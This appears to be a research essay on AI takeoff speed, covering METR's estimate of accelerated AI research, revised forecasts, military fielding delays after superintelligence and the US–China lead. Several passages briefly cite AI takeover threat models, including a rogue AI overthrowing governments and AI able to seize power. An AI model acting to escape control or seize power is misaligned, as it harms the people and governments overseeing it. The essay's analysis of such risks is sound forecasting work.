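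This test leaves out several things, most importantly growth in compute. In *AI 2027*, compute roughly doubles each year. If the limit rises in proportion, as it does in the formula for complements once researchers are plentiful, a limit that starts at 25 gives a takeoff of about 2.2 years instead of five. One that starts at 10 gives about 3.2 years instead of twelve. Larger training runs would shorten both further by producing better AI directly. The human-only times are also guesses, and a real bottleneck would tighten gradually. So even if the sceptics are right about software alone, takeoff could last only a few years if compute keeps growing.

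That would make chips more important to the rivalry. In the scenario, OpenBrain has about twice as much compute as its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in August 2027. If compute limited OpenBrain's multiplier to 25, it would limit DeepCent's to about 12.5. If both companies started from the same superhuman coder and their compute stopped growing, OpenBrain would reach superintelligence after five years and DeepCent after nine and a half. China could shorten that gap by stealing better models along the way, but stealing one superhuman coder wouldn't keep it close.

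## Measured speedups in AI research and the forecasts revised in their light

AI is now measurably speeding up AI research, though by far less than in the later chapters of *AI 2027*. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that takeoff could start soon, but weaker evidence about how fast it would go, because nobody has observed the speedup with compute held fixed.

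### From faster coding to faster research

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

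That result is now out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the new trial probably understated the benefit.

The first trial still matters because it showed how badly people judge their own speedup. Anthropic used such judgments in its February 2026 risk report, after asking its staff how much its models helped them. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the report overlooked a large speedup before full automation, which METR measured later that year.

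Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doubles its speed. The same work then takes three-quarters as long, so the researcher's output rises by a third. If compute for experiments stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, a third more labour speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 15%.

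The share of research that AI does is another separate quantity, and one of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic put AI's share at 26% in August. If people did the other 74% at their old pace, the same staff would produce about 35% more. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still direct closely. It could also be smaller, if the automated work was the least valuable.

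### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR avoided most of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

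Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A METR chart in 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the rate rising from about 15 points a year to about 29.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

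Outsiders can't easily check the result. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the index, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best public score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of that trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

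METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, although METR took no payment for the work and could say where the redactions mattered.

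METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% is the least certain number in this calculation.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public August report, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's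 Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it.

### How much of the progress came from compute

Some of this evidence supports a software-only acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

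On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It discusses whether AI companies could agree on limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training (lower is better). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives a detailed account. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. By that estimate, those Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, yet they are vastly more capable.

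Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Because his figures count one training run at a time, they show that software can improve quickly without much larger runs, but not that it could improve as quickly if the company's total compute stopped growing.

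Total compute has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding doesn't rule this out, because it concerns training compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI caused less of the acceleration, and a software-only takeoff would be slower than METR's numbers suggest.

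Estimates of algorithmic progress leave the same question open. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and public datasets. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better models 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year.

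The two results measure different things. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, looked only at the first stage of training and had no access to the companies' secret methods. Part of the difference between the results could come from methods that help more at larger scales, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. The gains from better data don't necessarily depend on scale in this way, but if companies use AI to generate the data, that takes compute too.

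Reinforcement learning may also have provided a burst of easy progress. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 had almost the same pretraining loss, but 机器之心 reports that their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. Companies had only recently begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Such gains could fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, as Kokotajlo warned in December 2025, when he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Since then, scores on Anthropic's index have risen faster.

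### Why the AI 2027 team moved its forecasts later, then earlier

Kokotajlo had given that warning along with a new model of timelines and takeoff, which replaced the two behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's central inputs. The old one produced a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The five-year difference breaks down roughly as follows:

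| Change to the model | Added delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Progress depends on compute for experiments, not just on labour | 1 year |

The biggest reason for the later date was a lower estimate of the early speedup. Part of that reduction corrected mistakes in the old model, but the forecasters had also become more pessimistic about how much partial automation would speed up research.

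The team also graded the early predictions in *AI 2027* and found that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches automated coding 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, automated coding would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

That April update already moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that AI's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

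METR's report caused a larger change in forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven speedup puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

The five months refer to the speedup alone, while the earlier grade covered many predictions, so the two don't conflict. The multipliers in the story are also not directly comparable with METR's figure, because they apply to algorithms and METR measured total progress. A total speedup of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast if they account for half of progress, but close to 1.7 times as fast if they account for nearly all of it.

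The five-month lead also depends on METR's higher estimate. If the lower figure of 1.4 is more accurate and AI still causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. In the story, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as normal in mid-2026, which makes total progress 1.25 times as fast. Actual progress would then be roughly on the story's schedule, which is still much earlier than the team expected in December.

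### What an earlier start implies about speed

An earlier start needn't mean a faster takeoff. Evidence about the start date affects takeoff speed only if the same cause drives both.

In the old *AI 2027* model, once AI does all the research, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes three months, four doublings take less than eight months. In the central case of the newer AI Futures Model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only the AI's research taste improves. With the same three-month first doubling, four doublings then take 16 months. Growing compute would shorten this.

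Doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the old model in 17% of all simulated runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Reaching a superhuman coder early is therefore a sign of a faster takeoff in this model, because an AI that helps research a lot before full automation usually helps a lot afterwards too. Even so, most of these early runs have a slower feedback loop than *AI 2027* assumed.

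Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was real. He suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. Both effects seem plausible, but the model captures the link much better than the effect of accumulated compute.

The team's views on takeoff had been changing too. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three years. By mid-2026, in his supplement to *AI 2040*, his median for an unrestrained race was about a year, but the endpoint was AI that could seize power rather than superintelligence.

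Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the report strong evidence for an earlier start and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. To explain the second judgement, he divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

In an earlier version of the post, Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have added much useful labour. He strengthens his view of the third stage slightly, since some recent progress came because progress was easier to make. He barely changes his view of the second, where compute could become the bottleneck. A speedup of about two times rules out the most extreme bottleneck theories, but not more plausible ones in which compute becomes a constraint later.

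The standard formula for combining labour and compute supports him. With equal weights and fixed compute, an elasticity below about 0.43 would keep research from reaching 1.7 times its normal pace. This counts against the lowest estimates, such as Whitfill and Wu's figure near zero. But a speedup of 1.7 would take 3.3 times as much labour with an elasticity of 0.71, which caps research at less than six times its normal pace, and 2.6 times as much with an elasticity of 2, which sets no cap. Nobody can measure the labour that AI supplies precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, and compute wasn't fixed. The present speedup is what we should expect before either a takeoff of months or one of many years.

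### Who changed their minds in late 2026

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called the report "the most important update we have gotten about AI risk" in a couple of years. She said that a naive reading points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The report surprised other specialists too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his forecast only a little, because he had already taken the AI companies' warnings seriously.

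The most striking change came from Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* was one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed both sides of the compute debate on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

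Tadepalli, by contrast, first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings, then became less comfortable with them. Besides his point about compute, he objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Reaching that level may require data from fields outside AI, which could be slow to collect. This is a good objection to reading METR's result as a forecast of superintelligence, and it matters especially for weapons research, where much of the data comes from physical tests or is secret.

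In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions whether benchmark results apply to real work at all. He compares forecasts of AI's time horizon with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *AI 2027* gives horizons more than 100 times as long as those in either company's data.

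A gap of that size may only delay the progress that the forecasts predict. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI makes up a factor of 33 in about 20 months and a factor of 111 in about 27. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay has no clear end. Five months of data from one company can't settle this, but this kind of evidence should count most, since automating research means doing real research tasks.

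### What the speedup has done to the lead

So far, the measured speedup adds only a little to the value of an American lead. The *AI 2027* team put China about four months behind in August 2026. If research moves twice as fast as before, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace. In the scenario's August 2027 chapter, a two-month lead equals about four years of such progress.

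The US lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest, because companies keep their best models to themselves for a time. According to figures in 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. At 29 points a year, that difference represents nearly three months of progress. If Chinese companies had nothing similar in reserve, a four-month gap between released models would mean a lead of about seven months. A rival government would have trouble detecting the extra months, and because a company can use its unreleased models for research, it would have the full benefit of them if takeoff began.

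## How long military effects would take after superintelligence

A country with a new superintelligence still faces a fielding delay before its armed forces improve. The two best-known scenarios imply roughly these delays for different military effects, counting from superintelligence:

| Military effect | What it needs besides the AI | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
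| Cyberattacks and intelligence analysis | Access to networks and data | Almost none | None, since AI cyberattacks begin months earlier |
| Planning and command | Commanders' trust and working communications | No estimate | Up to a year |
| New weapons | Testing and production | Very short for small drone swarms, about two years for weapons that could disarm a nuclear rival | One month for the first drones and missiles, over a year for large arsenals |
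| A larger industrial base | Factories, machine tools and materials | Perhaps a few years before robots get going | A few months to a year to reach a million robots a month |

The delays in *AI 2027* are shortest in its slowdown ending, where companies start converting factories two months before superintelligence. An AI that already outperforms top experts at nearly everything directs the conversion.

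### Cyberattacks and intelligence

A hacking AI can be used as soon as there are chips to run it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre and Predd of RAND use the term "wonder weapon" for an invention that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Their example is a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. But they argue that breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, nuclear weapons being the main exception, and that a military's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it.

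Even a perfect hacker can attack only the systems it can reach. In *AI 2027*, the first American attacks on China's main data centre do little damage because China has disconnected it from outside networks. Weapons may be even harder to reach. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that soldiers generally operate military equipment by hand, keep it under guard and leave it off the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

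Steckler writes about a rogue AI that tries to overthrow governments, but the point applies equally to an AI that attacks on a government's orders. It weakens Aschenbrenner's suggestion that superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's military. The helicopters would still fly, although hackers could do serious damage within days or weeks by cutting off an army's orders, fuel and spare parts.

Intelligence analysis has fewer obstacles because the data has already been collected. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the United States collects vast amounts of information on its enemies and has close to a million people working on intelligence. A superintelligence could study every item closely without any new satellites.

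### Planning and command

The US military already uses AI to choose targets, and its experience in the 2026 war with Iran suggests how much it gains from faster planning alone. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. According to an official cited in the report, Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

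The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day. The old process could not have kept up with that pace, but image recognition alone could have. The last fivefold gain therefore produced far more targets than American forces hit on an average day, presumably because aircraft and munitions had become the limit. Steckler adds that the United States struggled to turn the bombing into favourable strategic results. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI also helped summarise intelligence and plan groups of strikes in that war, and predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents over the next few years.

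In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon starts buying AI services from OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow their integration. The real Pentagon has adopted office software faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the department launched an internal AI platform 54 days after the order to build it. About six months later, the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce. A Google employee wrote the article, and Google helps to supply the platform. User counts also don't measure how much people's work has changed. Even so, the rollout is good evidence that a superintelligence could be on most military desks within months.

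Putting AI in charge of operations is harder. An article in War on the Rocks says the Pentagon has removed many of its own barriers to AI over 18 months but still lacks the policies, workforce and infrastructure for broad adoption. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a similar point from former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who compared AI to a feast served to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

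A dispute between a government and its AI supplier could also delay military use. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A government would have even more reason to worry about who could influence a superintelligence.

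The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably did not delay the military much, because OpenAI and Google signed contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted, as Steckler notes. Such a dispute would matter more if one company were far ahead of the rest, as OpenBrain is in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, however, officials share control of the company through a joint committee, and their remaining doubts fade as the AI wins every war game and both militaries fear falling behind.

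Communications are a harder problem. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026), Daniels advises the US military to assume that it will have poor connections or none in most future operations. The robots in *AI 2027* are smarter than people only while they are connected to large AIs in data centres. Without that connection, they rely on smaller onboard AIs, which are good enough for most simple jobs. So an enemy that can jam the robots' signals doesn't have to fight the superintelligence directly, at least until someone can fit much better AI into a drone.

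### From research to a weapon

Pruet and colleagues give an example of how faster research could affect existing weapons. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would reach a level by 2040 that was otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on being hard to find. Before the last of them first deploys, sensing science would be fifty years past the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

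This is a useful warning about weapons that take decades to plan and then serve for decades more. But the example covers only scientific knowledge, and finding submarines also requires sensors in the water. One possibility is a large network of magnetic sensors made with superconductors that work at higher temperatures. AI was beginning to help researchers look for such materials in early 2026, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Someone would then have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal only five years of sensing research at the normal pace, and a rival could use its own AI to make submarines quieter.

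Testing can take longer than design. The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew a year after the US Navy awarded the contract, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations for another six years. Steckler gives this and two other histories, and the last column below shows what a tenfold speedup of the whole process would do:

| Weapon | Contract | In service | Time taken | Ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
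| THAAD missile defence | 1992 | 2008 | 16 years | 19 months |
| Fire Scout helicopter | 2012 | 2019 | 7 years | 8 months |
| LUCAS attack drone | 2025 | 2026 | Under a year | About a month |

With a four-month lead, only LUCAS, the cheap drone, would be ready before the rival had the same AI. LUCAS was quick to field partly because its makers copied an Iranian drone already proven in war. It is also cheap enough that the military can afford to lose some while learning to use it. A government in a hurry would do best to start with weapons like this, though they are also the easiest for a rival to copy.

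A superintelligence would avoid some delays completely. THAAD's manufacturer told Congress that the system's early test failures came from rushed development and poor quality control. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect excellent simulations to reduce the need for physical experiments. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the information it has about the enemy. America's Switchblade drone performed poorly in Ukraine because early testing hadn't prepared it for Russian jamming. An enemy with its own advanced AI would be even harder to predict.

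### Procurement, supply chains and training

In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator programme to deliver thousands of autonomous drones and other systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Officials told Steckler that one problem was the lack of a separate budget. The money came from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

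American drones also depend on batteries and rare earth minerals from China, the country they would probably have to fight. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer said that building drones in America without Chinese parts was "literally 100 times more expensive". AI adds to the competition for supplies. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes for engines with data centres, which use the same models in their generators.

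Armies can also waste a technology after they get it. In 2006, American units in Iraq found that pairing attack helicopters with drones raised their mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later turned this into a formal programme built around an ageing drone, which it treated as an accessory for helicopter pilots. It kept the programme until 2025, although units had started leaving the drones behind when they deployed. The Army can be slow to make simpler changes too, and took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

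In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that America's problem with military AI is institutional rather than technological. If so, a superintelligence would help less than its intelligence suggests until the government changed how the military works.

But this record comes mostly from peacetime, and fear of defeat can remove many obstacles. Ukrainian leaders initially resisted cheap drones too, then gave way when the alternative was losing territory. Ukraine now uses about 9,000 a day. Steckler expects a total war to reduce most of the barriers he describes, though not the technical and industrial problems that money can't solve quickly. Building a new robot force would also avoid some of the difficulty of retraining an existing one. Future delays would therefore probably be shorter than those seen in peacetime, but the limits on parts and factories would remain.

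### Converting car factories

American factories make about a million cars a month. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying a tenth of those factories in February 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think these might produce 100,000 robots a month. Robot production is due to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, including self-driving vehicles and assembly equipment as well as humanoids. In the race ending, it reaches that level by the end of 2028.

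Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than car factories were converted to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. They imagine the AIs talking every worker through each step by phone while tracking every part from every supplier. As a precedent, they mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they don't take it at face value.

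*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that American wartime output grew 2.8-fold a year for fighter planes and 4.5-fold for tanks. Going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take 27 months at the fighter plane rate and 18 months at the tank rate. Five times faster, it would take between four and five and a half months, which fits the scenario's target for mid-2028. The target therefore follows from the guess that production would grow five times faster than it did in wartime, and we can't test that guess against the wartime record.

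Building new industries took longer than converting existing ones. Even with enormous government spending, the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Today, a full refit of an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. A fivefold speedup would cut that to between five and nine weeks, during which workers would have to remove the old machines, receive new ones and get them working. Superintelligent managers could eliminate a lot of waiting and confusion, but the new machines would still have to be manufactured before workers could install them.

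Whether the world could make a million robots a month depends on the kind of robot. In 2025 it made about 16 million drones, which is already more than a million a month, but only about 16,000 humanoids. Making a million humanoids a month would be about 750 times the 2025 rate and would require about 24 times the present supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

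Denain and Rivière also consider a surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the race ending. They think that three years later the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. In the race ending, annual production reaches 12 million robots after one year. If they were all humanoids, production would have to grow a little over three times as fast as in the plausible case. In the slowdown ending, it would have to grow more than seven times as fast as in that case.

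Their estimates assume human managers and mostly ignore robots that build other robots, so superintelligence should do better than the estimates suggest. The race ending therefore seems possible, while the slowdown ending looks too fast unless most of its robots are simple. Simple robots might be enough for a war. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without running into hard limits, and Ukraine's drone industry grew out of small workshops rather than purpose-built factories.

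### The industrial explosion

After converting the old factories, robots would start building new ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that an independent robot economy would double about once a year. It would grow faster at first, because the robots could buy parts from the human economy and scrap its unused equipment.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder uses them to calculate how fast physical output could grow if machines did all the work and the economy put as much as possible into building more machines. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years, and if half of all output went to other uses, it would double every 20 months.

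*The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, after allowing for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and for production methods better suited to cheap labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines that assemble materials at the molecular scale might copy themselves in weeks or days.

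These yearly doublings support a short fielding delay less than they seem to, because the robot sector would start out very small. If the robot economy began at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to match it. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because robots and the machine tools to make them would both be scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

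A government could still use the new factories' output for weapons first, as the Pentagon does in *AI 2027*. The time needed also depends heavily on the starting point. In the slow branch of Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China arms itself within about six months, but its AI begins with nearly a billion robots.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether the explosion will ever happen. But if a country is trying to use a lead of a few months, a delay of a few years could prevent it from doing so.

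### What the delay does to a lead

It seems natural to think that a long fielding delay uses up a short lead. If both countries have the same delay, it doesn't. Suppose America reaches superintelligence four months before China, and each needs two years to field a certain weapon. America has it in month 24 and China in month 28, so America still has it alone for four months. In general,

time alone with the weapon = lead + rival's delay − leader's delay

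| Lead | American delay | Chinese delay | America alone with the weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | Months 1 to 5 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 24 months | Months 24 to 28 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 8 months | Never, since China has it 12 months earlier |

The last row uses realistic figures for building a factory. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory can take as little as 6 to 9 months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. America could avoid most of that disadvantage by refitting car plants, as OpenBrain does. If America had to build new factories, China could arm itself first even if it reached superintelligence second. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a broader version of this possibility, in which authoritarian states achieve industrial dominance despite losing the race to AGI.

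If both countries take equally long to turn superintelligence into a weapon, a longer delay gives the rival more time before it faces the weapon. In the first row of the table, China has one month to notice and respond. In the second, it has two years, and it has its own superintelligence for the last 20 months. It could use that time to develop a countermeasure, so America's four months alone with the weapon might be worth much less.

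The leading country must choose when to stop designing a weapon and start building it. If its research runs ten times faster than normal, a weapon that takes a year to produce will be ten years of normal-speed research behind its newest designs when it enters service. Building early gives the rival less time but means fighting with an older weapon.

Even if an AI designed a weapon in secret, the rival country would probably notice the new factories needed to build it. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. The trailing country has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, as in *AI as Normal Technology*, but much more reason if the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage all at once.

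A delay in fielding new weapons makes a fast takeoff safer only if the trailing country expects to match those weapons in time. Otherwise, the delay just gives that country longer to attack. Cyberattacks, by contrast, may give the trailing country no warning, and the leader could use them to delay that country's weapons further while still building its own factories.

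## Whether a lead of months would be decisive between nuclear powers

A lead of a few months probably wouldn't let the United States or China disarm the other, even after a fast takeoff. The trailing country would have nearly the same AI before the leader could build the sensors and interceptors that a disarming attack needs. The biggest uncertainty is how much a superintelligence could do in its first weeks by hacking, or by studying intelligence its government already has.

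### What a few months are worth

Multiplying the lead by the speedup of military research gives the technology gap. None of the scenarios contains the table below, which just does this multiplication for a few cases:

| Lead | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.7 years | 8 years |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 17 years |
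| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years |

At the tenfold speedup that Aschenbrenner treats as a minimum, even a six-month lead would equal only five years of progress at the normal pace, far short of the 20-year gap he saw in the Gulf War. Matching that gap in six months would take a fortyfold speedup.

In *AI 2027*, the 50-fold speedup of September 2027 applies only to algorithms. China's lag of about two months therefore puts it about eight years behind in algorithmic progress, but not eight years behind in weapons.

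Knowing how many years one country leads by isn't enough to tell who would win, because a short lead matters most if the leader makes a breakthrough during it. Warships built five years apart can be almost identical, but the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years after its first test.

### How far apart the two countries are now

*AI 2027* puts China six months behind the United States in mid-2026 and two to three months behind in the second half of 2027. Measurements from late 2026 are close to that range. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity, which is probably the better guide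 to military use. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also put the overall American lead at about seven months, though he thinks it could easily reverse.

These figures exclude unreleased models. If American companies hold back models nearly three months ahead of their released ones, as Anthropic did in November, and Chinese companies do not, Raschka's three-month gap would be about six months.

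### Whether a lead would last

A RAND report on AGI and economic dominance describes two views of early leads. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, and only the time this takes is uncertain. In the second, AGI could let the leader make its lead permanent.

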